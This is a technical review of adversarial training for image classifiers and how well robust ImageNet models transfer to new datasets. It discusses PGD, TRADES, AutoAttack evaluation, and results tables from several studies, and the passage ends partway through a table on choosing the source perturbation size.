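# Adversarial training and transfer to new image tasks: what carries over, and how much depends on hyperparameters

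## Adversarial training, transfer learning and the three meanings of "it transfers"

Adversarial training trains a model, usually an image classifier, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image do not change the model's answer. Transfer learning adapts a model already trained on a large dataset to another dataset or task, which usually takes much less data and computing than training from scratch. Adversarial training takes a lot of computing and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. If its benefits carried over to new tasks, one group could do the training once and many others could reuse the result.

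Whether the benefits of adversarial training carry over to new image tasks depends partly on what a researcher counts as a benefit, and partly on settings such as the size of the changes made to the training images.

### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows a typical one, a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels "airliner" after a perturbation too faint to see is added. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that is the usual starting point for transfer learning in computer vision.

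Croce and Hein (2020) define an adversarial example precisely in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Suppose a model correctly assigns image x to class c. A valid image z is an adversarial example if its distance from x is at most ε, called the perturbation size, and the model's highest-scoring class for z is not c.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

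$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ is the model's weights, (x, y) is an image and its correct label drawn from the data distribution D, and E is the average over such pairs. The perturbation δ is added to the pixel values, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, meaning every δ of size ε or less. The loss L grows as the prediction gets worse, and is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model against that attack. At ε = 0 the inner maximisation drops out, leaving ordinary training.

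The usual tool for the inner part is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

With the weights held fixed, the computer calculates the gradient ∇, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to within ε. For example, a pixel value might start at 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 4/255 and α = 3/255. If a higher value raises the loss, the first step gives 103. The second would give 106, but the projection reduces it to 104.

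After a few such steps, training updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones. The mathematical result behind this shortcut, Danskin's theorem, assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, so the evidence for the method is mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Much worse perturbations might still exist, but gradient methods did not find them.

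Each attack step requires another pass through the network. With ten steps, adversarial fine-tuning takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 1,440 fine-tuning configurations.

Many studies replace the plain objective with TRADES, a loss that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the error under attack into two parts. One is the ordinary error. The other is the share of images that the model gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. In the form now common, the loss for one image is

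$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

where f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, x′ is the perturbed image, CE marks the cross-entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets the price of changing the prediction under attack.

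The loss of clean accuracy is larger on some datasets than on others. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5. Accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

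"TRADES" also refers to slightly different procedures. The original attack searches for the x′ that makes the two predictions disagree most, whereas *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses an attack that maximizes the ordinary cross-entropy for both of the losses it compares.

### Two ways to measure a perturbation

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, the rule for turning thousands of pixel changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ limit allows an attack to change every value, but only slightly. An ℓ2 limit allows it to make small changes to many values or large changes to a few.

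An ℓ∞ ε and an ℓ2 ε cannot be converted into each other, because each limit allows changes that the other forbids. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value changes by 4/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 6.1, so an attack within an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 can be about twice as large as an ℓ2 limit of 3 allows. An attack within that ℓ2 limit can change nine values from the minimum to the maximum, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

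Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 under each limit. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was similar, at 62.8% with ℓ2 ε = 3 and 63.9% with ℓ∞ ε = 4/255, compared with 75.8% for ordinary training. The limits are still not equivalent, because the two models were trained against different sets of image changes.

Even within ℓ2, perturbation sizes are not directly comparable across image resolutions. A perturbation of length 3, spread evenly, changes each value of a 224 × 224 image by about 2/255 and each value of a 32 × 32 image by about 14/255.

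### What a robust accuracy figure depends on

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. For large networks, researchers cannot in practice check every perturbation within ε, so they report accuracy under the attacks they ran. The true figure may be lower but not higher, because a better attack could find more errors.

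Zhang and colleagues published several such estimates for one CIFAR-10 model at one limit, ℓ∞ ε = 0.031. Its robust accuracy was 81.6% under the LBFGS attack, 61.4% under DeepFool, and 56.4% under PGD with 1,000 steps. Croce and Hein later lowered the estimate to 53.1%.

They did so with AutoAttack, which they built because PGD can fail and make a model look more robust than it is. One cause is the fixed step size α, which the tester has to guess. Their replacement, APGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

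Another cause is the cross-entropy loss itself. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even where adversarial examples exist. Researchers call such failures gradient masking. A second version of APGD therefore replaces cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). This is the gap between the correct class's raw score and the highest score among the other classes, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so larger scores alone no longer make the gradient round to zero.

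AutoAttack runs APGD with each of the two losses and adds FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. The variety matters because a model can withstand one attack and still be fooled by another. One model in Croce and Hein's tests kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.0% under the full set. Across 49 models with no random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

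*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, reports that Li and colleagues found TRADES can produce gradient masking at certain batch sizes, learning rates and values of β. A sweep over those settings that relied on PGD alone could therefore select a model that is harder for PGD to attack without being more robust. So researchers train with PGD or APGD, which are fast enough to run on every batch, and reserve AutoAttack for the final test.

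Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum standard, not as the strongest possible attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts criticism that AutoAttack is sensitive to image resolution, which is a concern for transfer studies that enlarge small images to fit an ImageNet model. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark.

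The evaluation ε matters just as much. Croce and Hein measured the robust accuracy of JEM-10, a classifier with 91% clean accuracy, as 48.0% at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports each model at four values of ε, from 1/255 to 8/255, which seems sensible.

### From source model to downstream task

Transfer begins with source training, usually on ImageNet. This produces a robust source model if the training is adversarial and an ordinary source model otherwise. The source ε is the limit on perturbation size during adversarial source training. The practitioner then replaces the final layer, which is tied to ImageNet's classes, and keeps the rest as the backbone. The new final layer starts with random weights and has one output for each class in the new dataset, the downstream task.

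The next step is to choose which weights to update and which images to train on. Linear probing trains only the new layer and freezes the backbone, while full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Ordinary adaptation uses the downstream images as they are, while adversarial fine-tuning adversarially perturbs them during training, within a limit called the fine-tuning ε. The two choices are independent, so a linear probe can also train on adversarial examples, as in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

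Salman and colleagues froze the backbone's weights in their linear probes but let its batch statistics change. Some layers use these running averages to rescale their inputs, so the "frozen" backbone could still adjust slightly to the new images.

### Three claims

When a paper says that adversarial training "transfers", it may be making any of three claims.

The clean-accuracy claim is that, after ordinary adaptation, a robust source model classifies unaltered downstream images better than an ordinary source model does. It doesn't cover whether the adapted model resists attacks. Salman and colleagues tested the claim on twelve datasets.

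The survival claim is that a robust source model stays resistant to attack after ordinary adaptation. This is the version that would let people do adversarial training only once. In 2026, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* still posed it as the fundamental question for robust foundation models. The paper's answer is encouraging, but it is a theoretical result about simplified transformers that adapt to new tasks from examples in their input, which is quite different from fine-tuning an image network.

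The head-start claim is that adversarial fine-tuning gives a better final result when it starts from a robust source model than from an ordinary one. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect this, since it reports that adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary source models often goes badly even at small ε. But establishing the claim requires a direct comparison with robust source models.

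The claims are easy to confuse. A 2019 paper by Shafahi and colleagues mainly studied whether robust source models preserve robustness on downstream tasks. According to Salman and colleagues, it also found that ordinary source models gave better clean accuracy, the opposite of their own result. More recent work tends to distinguish the goals. For example, *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) lists clean accuracy, resistance to attack, and resistance that persists across tasks as separate aims.

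The invented figures below show how one of these claims can be true when another is false. All are percentages, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255.

| Source model | Clean accuracy after ordinary adaptation | Robust accuracy after ordinary adaptation | Robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84 | 0 | 41 |
| Robust model A | 87 | 2 | 40 |
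| Robust model B | 79 | 31 | 52 |

Model A supports the clean-accuracy claim but not the other two. A hospital that wanted a better classifier and faced no attackers should choose it. Model B's clean accuracy is five points lower than the ordinary model's, but it keeps a good deal of robustness and is the best starting point for adversarial fine-tuning.

How well B's robustness survived depends on the comparison. Its 31% is far above the ordinary model's zero but substantially below the 52% that adversarial fine-tuning achieves from the same starting point.

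### The settings at each stage

A hyperparameter is a setting that the practitioner fixes before training, unlike a weight, which the model learns. Besides those already described, the main ones are the learning rate (the size of each weight update), weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights towards zero) and the number of epochs (passes through the training data).

| Stage | Settings to choose | Example |
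|---|---|---|
| Source training | Architecture, norm, source ε, attack steps and step size, learning rate, weight decay, epochs | Salman and colleagues: ℓ2 ε from 0.01 to 5, or ℓ∞ ε from 0.5/255 to 8/255; three attack steps of 2ε/3; learning rate 0.1; weight decay 0.0001; 90 epochs |
| Ordinary adaptation | Which weights to update, learning rate, weight decay, epochs, image size, data augmentation | Salman and colleagues: learning rate 0.01 or 0.001; weight decay 0.0005; 150 epochs; 224 × 224 pixels |
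| Adversarial fine-tuning | The adaptation settings, plus norm, fine-tuning ε, attack steps, loss and β | *A Guide to Robust Generalization*: ℓ∞ ε = 4/255; ten APGD steps; cross-entropy, or TRADES with β = 1; 5 or 50 epochs |
| Evaluation | Attack, norm, ε, number of test images | *A Guide to Robust Generalization*: AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255, ℓ2 ε = 2 and ℓ1 ε = 75 (ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes); at most 1,000 images per dataset |

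Studies differ in which of these they tune. For full fine-tuning, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* searched over separate learning rates and weight decays for the backbone and the final layer, and over whether to lower the learning rate gradually. Each configuration had 140 minutes of computing for the search. The study fixed the fine-tuning ε at 4/255. It also fixed β at 1, on the grounds that plain adversarial training has no matching parameter and tuning β would give TRADES an unfair advantage. Fixing β makes the comparison between the two losses fairer, but the study doesn't show how they would rank at another ε or how TRADES would do with a β chosen for each dataset.

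## Clean accuracy on new datasets: robust against ordinary source models

Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained ImageNet models often transfer to new datasets better than ordinary ones, even though adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy. This differs from the pattern Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019, when models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better on new datasets. The size of the robust models' advantage depends heavily on the dataset and the method of adaptation.

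### Results on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues used four convolutional networks from the ResNet family: ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and two versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide (WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4). For each network, they compared an ordinary source model with robust ones trained at up to nine values of ℓ2 ε. They then adapted the models to twelve datasets using unaltered images.

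The table gives the clean accuracy, in per cent, of the best ordinary and best robust models on each dataset, averaged over ten runs. Where classes differ in size, the figure is usually the average of the per-class accuracies.

| Dataset | Training images | Linear probing, ordinary | Linear probing, robust | Full fine-tuning, ordinary | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
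| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| Cars | 8,144 | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Food | 75,750 | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 19,850 | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 3,030 | 90.01 | 92.54 | 94.85 | 95.67 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 32,677 | 48.40 | 50.75 | 75.90 | 76.41 |
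| Caltech-256 (objects) | 15,420 | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 3,680 | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| DTD (textures) | 3,760 | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |

With linear probing, the robust model is more accurate on all twelve datasets, but its lead ranges from 21 points on CIFAR-100 to less than a quarter of a point on Flowers, Pets and DTD. The average lead is 5.2 points, and the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of it.

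With full fine-tuning, the robust model's average lead falls to about 0.8 points. The lead is three points on CIFAR-100 and zero on Cars, while the ordinary model is very slightly ahead on Flowers and Pets. The robust model was significantly better on eight datasets, and there was no clear difference on the other four. Full fine-tuning can change the backbone's features, which probably explains why the choice of source model matters less.

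Full fine-tuning from an ordinary model beats linear probing from a robust one on every dataset in the table. A practitioner who can update all the weights will usually gain more from doing that than from changing the source model.

### How much of the lead comes from selection?

The robust models had more chances to do well, because each architecture had only one ordinary model, while the robust figure is the best result from several values of ε. Salman and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing ε, the architecture and the training settings with one set of random seeds and reporting results from another, which prevents a single lucky run from determining the result.

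The paper lists a training set and a test set for each dataset but describes no separate validation set, so the hyperparameter search may have used test images. If it did, new seeds would not remove the bias, because the chosen settings would still be the ones that happened to suit those images.

The paper's detailed results suggest roughly how much this could matter. Linear probing from the ordinary ResNet-50 gives 57.94% on CIFAR-100 in one table and 55.57% in another. On DTD, the same architecture scores 68.14% at ε = 0, 70.21% at 0.01 and 67.52% at 0.03, although these source models should be nearly identical. A two-point lead for the best of many candidates is therefore weak evidence, but a lead of 14 or 21 points is far too large to explain this way.

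With linear probing on CIFAR-100, the ordinary WRN-50-4 scores 57.68% and the robust version with ε = 0.01 scores 72.88%, but robustness to such small perturbations seems unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The two models also have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (77.91% and 78.02%), and the narrower networks show no comparable jump at this ε. The ordinary WRN-50-4 may be unusually poor, or its training may have differed in some unnoticed way. Either explanation would fit the figures better, though the figures can't confirm it.

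WRN-50-4 has the best robust result on all twelve datasets in the detailed linear-probing figures. Without it, the best robust model among the other three architectures still leads the best ordinary one by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, but by only about three points on Aircraft and Cars and under two on Caltech-101. On the other seven datasets, the robust model leads by less than one point or the ordinary model does better.

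### ImageNet accuracy and network width

Salman and colleagues proposed that higher ImageNet accuracy and greater robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. Adversarial training raises robustness but lowers accuracy, so by their account it should both help and hurt transfer.

To test the part about accuracy, they took six more architectures, from the large DenseNet-161 to the small MNASNet, and trained an ordinary version and a robust version (ℓ2 ε = 3) of each. They then measured how well ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy after full fine-tuning, using R², the share of the variation in transfer accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. On CIFAR-10, R² was 0.79 for the ordinary models and 0.97 for the robust ones.

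Each robust network was 11 to 21 points less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary version of the same network, but more accurate on CIFAR-10. For example, the ordinary DenseNet-161 scored 77.37% on ImageNet and 97.84% on CIFAR-10, while the robust version scored 66.12% and 98.67%.

The close fit on CIFAR-10 is not typical. Only three of the seven datasets tested this way had a higher R² for the robust models than for the ordinary ones. Each R² is also calculated from just six networks, so one odd result, such as the robust MNASNet's 26.98% on Flowers, can change it a lot. The evidence supports the claim that ImageNet accuracy still matters among robust models, but not that it generally predicts their transfer better than that of ordinary models.

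The part about robustness is harder to test, because few pairs of models have equal accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-18 and the WRN-50-4 trained with ε = 3 come close, with ImageNet accuracies of 69.79% and 69.67%. With linear probing, the robust model is ahead on seven datasets, including by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 26 on CIFAR-100. It is behind on the other five, including by about six points on both DTD and Birdsnap, even though it is a much larger network. So at equal accuracy, robustness helps a great deal on some datasets and seems to hurt on others, at least at this fairly large ε.

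Earlier work by Azizpour and colleagues had found that widening a network hurt transfer. Salman and colleagues found that as width increased, linear-probing accuracy leveled off or fell for ordinary models but kept rising for robust ones. On Birdsnap, the ordinary models scored 48.35%, 47.54% and 45.45% at one, two and four times the width of ResNet-50, while the models trained with ε = 3 scored 37.10%, 38.23% and 39.91%.

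The rise among robust models appears on most of the datasets, but the fall among ordinary models is less certain because it depends largely on the same doubtful WRN-50-4. The fall also disappears with full fine-tuning, where the three ordinary models score 73.38%, 74.87% and 75.71% on Birdsnap.

All of these are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Their results can't show whether the advantage holds for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or for backbones pretrained on much larger datasets.

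### Small datasets and short training

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, with fewer source models and varying amounts of downstream data. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three robust ones. They adapted the models to six datasets, using random subsets of 100 to 25,600 images and the full training sets, and fine-tuned 14,400 models in total.

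Their main results come from a method between linear probing and full fine-tuning. They replaced the final layer, trained it together with the network's last three blocks (each with three convolutional layers), and froze the rest. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, first for the ordinary model and then for the model trained with ℓ2 ε = 3.

| Dataset | 100 images | 1,600 images | 12,800 images | All images |
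|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.50 / 37.90 | 62.14 / 77.84 | 88.70 / 92.86 | 95.33 / 96.02 |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 34.29 / 51.76 | 74.06 / 84.95 | 94.32 / 96.21 | 98.07 / 98.35 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 68.69 / 83.83 | 94.47 / 97.13 | 98.52 / 99.11 | 99.19 / 99.42 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 66.11 / 71.80 | 85.39 / 87.58 | 91.56 / 92.09 | 94.51 / 94.72 |
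| CIFAR-10 | 48.49 / 51.89 | 79.74 / 83.76 | 91.95 / 93.20 | 95.36 / 95.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.97 / 8.54 | 37.88 / 45.64 | 69.92 / 71.61 | 78.49 / 79.24 |

The robust models' lead is largest on SVHN and KMNIST, which look least like ImageNet. It reaches 25 points on SVHN with 400 images. With all the training data, the lead is less than one point on every dataset, and those figures come from single runs.

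With all the training data, a network trained from scratch on SVHN, KMNIST or MNIST beat both transferred models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the network trained from scratch could change all its weights, but it suggests that the robust model's advantage on such tasks matters mainly when labels are scarce.

Scarce labels alone do not give robust models an advantage. Salman and colleagues found almost no lead with linear probing on Flowers, Pets and DTD, which are among their smallest datasets. The largest leads were on the CIFAR datasets, which have 50,000 training images each. The kind of image seems to matter more. Utrera and colleagues used six datasets, all with images of lower resolution than ImageNet's, and enlarged the images to fit the network.

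They also reported that robust models learn faster. With 3,200 training images, the robust model was ahead on all six datasets after 11 epochs and after 21, out of 150. But it was also ahead at the end of training, so the early lead doesn't show that it improved faster. Every model used the same starting learning rate (0.1) and weight decay, and an ordinary model might have caught up sooner with settings chosen for it.

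These results conflict with those of Shafahi and colleagues, who found that ordinary source models did better in experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues pointed out that Shafahi's robust model used an ℓ∞ limit of 5 (presumably 5/255), whereas theirs used an ℓ2 limit of 3. The norm alone can't explain the disagreement, because Salman and colleagues also tested ℓ∞ source models, and those trained with ε = 4/255 and 8/255 beat the ordinary models on both datasets, with linear probing and with full fine-tuning. Differences in the other training settings may be responsible.

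### Features closer to those people use

Both groups drew on a hypothesis from Engstrom and colleagues (2019). Adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, so it may learn features closer to the ones people use, and these may be useful for more tasks. One piece of evidence is that a computer can approximately reconstruct an image from a robust model's features, which is much harder with an ordinary model's.

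Utrera and colleagues looked for signs that robust models rely more on shape and less on texture. They used Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures in photographs with unrelated ones but keeps the shapes. Without further training, the robust ResNet-50 classified 20.1% of these images correctly and the ordinary one 11.4%.

Reduced reliance on texture might contribute to the advantage of adversarially trained models, but it doesn't account for all of it. Training on Stylized ImageNet also reduces reliance on texture, yet Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained models transferred better than models trained that way on every dataset they compared.

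Utrera and colleagues also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the model's loss on a particular test image. The calculation approximates what would happen if training gave one image slightly more weight:

$$I(x_{\text{train}}, x_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{train}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{test}})$$

The gradient for the training image describes how the loss on that image changes with the model's weights θ. The inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, converts this gradient into an estimated shift in the weights. The gradient for the test image then converts that shift into an estimated change in the test image's loss.

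The comparison used CIFAR-10 models fine-tuned on 3,200 images. For the robust model, the most influential training image belonged to the same class as the test image in 78.6% of cases, compared with 55.1% for the ordinary model. For one test image of a blue car, the most influential training image was a similar blue car for the robust model and a red truck for the ordinary one.

The robust model was only about four points more accurate, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the gap in matching labels. The result is good evidence that the robust backbone groups images of the same class more consistently. It is weaker evidence of human-like features, since two images can share a label without looking alike. It also doesn't show that the grouping causes the better transfer.

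### A theory of better representations

A mathematical explanation comes from Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*. They studied a simplified model with many source tasks, each of which asks the learner to separate two classes. In task t, an input is

$$x = y\,\mu_t + \eta$$

where the label y is +1 or −1, μ_t is the signal for that task and η is random noise. Inputs have p values, but the signals of all the tasks lie in a shared space of only r dimensions. If the learner can find this space from the source tasks, it needs only a few examples to learn the target task. The shared space plays the part of the backbone.

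The learner first finds a weight vector β for each source task, with length at most 1. It then finds the r directions that best summarise all of these vectors. Suppose μ̂ is the average of yx over a task's training examples, which serves as an estimate of the signal. Ordinary training makes β point along μ̂, with length 1. An ℓ2 attack can always push an input directly against β, which adds ε‖β‖ to the loss, so adversarial training solves

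$$\min_{\|\beta\|\le 1}\; -\langle \beta, \hat{\mu}\rangle + \varepsilon\|\beta\|$$

If β points along μ̂, this loss equals ‖β‖(ε − ‖μ̂‖). The loss is lowest at ‖β‖ = 1, as in ordinary training, if the signal μ̂ is longer than ε, and at β = 0 if it is shorter. With ε = 1, for example, a task with a signal of length 3 is unaffected, but a task with a signal of length 0.5 is not learned.

Adversarial training therefore removes the tasks with weak signals, which give the noisiest estimates of the shared space. This can improve the representation even though the model does worse on the removed tasks, which would explain how a source model can become less accurate on its own data yet transfer better. The benefit depends on ε lying between the weak signals and the strong ones. If ε is larger than every signal, training removes all the tasks and the model learns nothing about the shared space.

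The benefit also disappears if every task has a similar signal strength. Deng and colleagues proved that ordinary training is already close to the best possible in that case, unless the signals have other special structure.

For ℓ∞ attacks, Deng and colleagues considered sparsity, meaning that only a few input values carry any signal. Here adversarial training sets the weight of an input value to zero if its average signal is below ε. The main term in the error bound then depends on s² instead of p, where s is roughly the number of useful values. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this helps with a 224 × 224 colour image only if fewer than about 390 of its 150,528 values are useful. Most photographs of objects surely have more. They note that images can become sparse after a suitable transformation, but an ℓ∞ limit on pixels doesn't generally remain one after that transformation.

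The theory shows how adversarial training could help, but applying it to real networks requires several unproven assumptions. The model is linear, and the theorems for both norms compare upper bounds on the error, so a smaller upper bound for adversarial training doesn't prove that its error is smaller.

Deng and colleagues also tested linear probing from ResNet-18 on six datasets, and adversarial training helped on all of them. On Pets, for example, it raised accuracy from 49.0% to 59.6% when the source data was ImageNet with a tenth of the images labelled and the rest given labels predicted by another model.

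For these tests, however, they shrank every target image to 32 × 32 pixels before enlarging it again. Salman and colleagues used Pets images at their normal size and found the reverse. Linear probing from a ResNet-18 trained with the same ℓ2 ε of 1 gave 83.61% accuracy, compared with 89.55% from the ordinary model. The source training also differed between the studies, so resolution may not be the only cause, but the low-resolution experiments are weak evidence about images of ordinary quality.

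### Regularisation as the alternative

A different explanation is regularisation, which restricts the functions a network can learn. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argued that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer. In their view, adversarial training helps because it regularises the network, and other forms of regularisation can help without making the model robust.

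They began with an example in which all real inputs lie on a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. Accuracy on the source and target tasks depends only on what the model does on the surface, but an attack can move an input off it. Changing the model's behaviour off the surface can therefore make the model more or less robust without affecting transfer.

Their general result concerns the gap between the target loss, after fitting a new final layer, and the source loss. If F is the set of backbones that training can produce, f is a backbone and g is a final layer, then

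$$\text{target loss} - \text{source loss} \;\le\; \sup_{f\in F}\Big|\inf_{g}\ell_S(g\circ f) - \inf_{g}\ell_T(g\circ f)\Big|$$

where ℓ_S and ℓ_T are the losses on the source and target data. The right-hand side is the largest gap that any backbone in F could have, using the best final layer for each dataset. Regularisation makes F smaller, and the largest gap in a smaller set can't be larger than before.

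The paper shows that, for ReLU networks, penalizing changes in the output under attack can shrink F in this way. The proof requires ε to be small enough that the attack doesn't switch any units on or off.

This argument limits only the gap between source and target loss, but practitioners care about the target loss itself. A backbone that is equally bad on both datasets has a gap of zero. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that strong regularisation can raise the source loss, and that good transfer requires both a small gap and a small source loss.

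The same problem affects the main score in their experiments, which is the change in target accuracy minus the change in source accuracy, both relative to an ordinary model. If regularisation lowers source accuracy from 70% to 50% and target accuracy from 75% to 70%, the score is +15, even though the regularised model is worse on the target task.

Xu and colleagues used linear probing on two pairs of datasets, ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 to SVHN. In one experiment they controlled the size of the final layer's weights during source training. Larger weights led to a backbone with smaller outputs, a better transfer score and lower robustness. The correlation between robustness and the transfer score was about −0.9, so more robust models don't always transfer better by this measure.

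The paper also reports that most of the regularisation methods and image alterations it tested could beat ordinary training on ordinary target accuracy, and some settings beat adversarial training too. Other settings, such as a strong penalty on the backbone's sensitivity to its input, lowered target accuracy. These results give good reason to doubt that robustness itself causes better transfer, but they don't overturn the finding that adversarially trained models do better on CIFAR-10. The paper uses CIFAR-10 as the target for models trained on ImageNet because the earlier results were strongest there.

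In their experiments, blurring the ImageNet source images, or shrinking and re-enlarging them, improved the transfer score on CIFAR-10 but lowered robustness. Utrera and colleagues had found a related effect with Caltech-101 images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, on which the robust model scored 83.7% and the ordinary one 79.1%. These results, along with the robust models' large leads on the CIFAR datasets, suggest that adversarial training helps partly by discouraging a network from relying on fine detail, which enlarged small images don't contain. If so, a practitioner with low-resolution images might get some of the benefit by blurring the source images, which takes much less computation.

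General-purpose regularisation may not provide the full benefit of adversarial training. Utrera and colleagues trained one source model on images with random Gaussian noise, and it transferred better than the ordinary model on all six of their datasets. Adversarial training did better still on all six, even with a single attack step, but they tried only one level of noise.

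## Choosing the source perturbation size for a given dataset

The robust models' lead in clean accuracy depends on choosing a suitable source ε for each dataset. With linear probing, a ResNet-50 trained with ℓ2 ε = 3 beats the ordinary one by 21 points on CIFAR-100 but trails it by 11 on Birdsnap. The source ε is separate from the fine-tuning ε, which *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* varies on a schedule. All the results below are for models adapted on unaltered images.

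### How the best ε varies

Salman and colleagues report that the best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and that values about ten times smaller tended to work better on their other ten datasets. The table shows their clean accuracies (%) for ResNet-50 with linear probing at six of the ten ε values they tried. The last two columns give the best of all ten values for each adaptation method.

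| Dataset | ε = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Best ε, linear probing | Best ε, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 85.35 | 91.10 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 94.16 | 3 | 3 and 5 (tie) |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 65.61 | 74.18 | 77.14 | 79.43 | 78.20 | 3 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 38.79 | 41.64 | 41.83 | 39.32 | 37.65 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 90.54 | 91.04 | 91.07 | 87.43 | 84.35 | 1 | 0.03 |
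| Cars | 44.52 | 46.15 | 47.28 | 45.58 | 40.34 | 36.32 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 49.19 | 47.48 | 45.38 | 37.10 | 30.95 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
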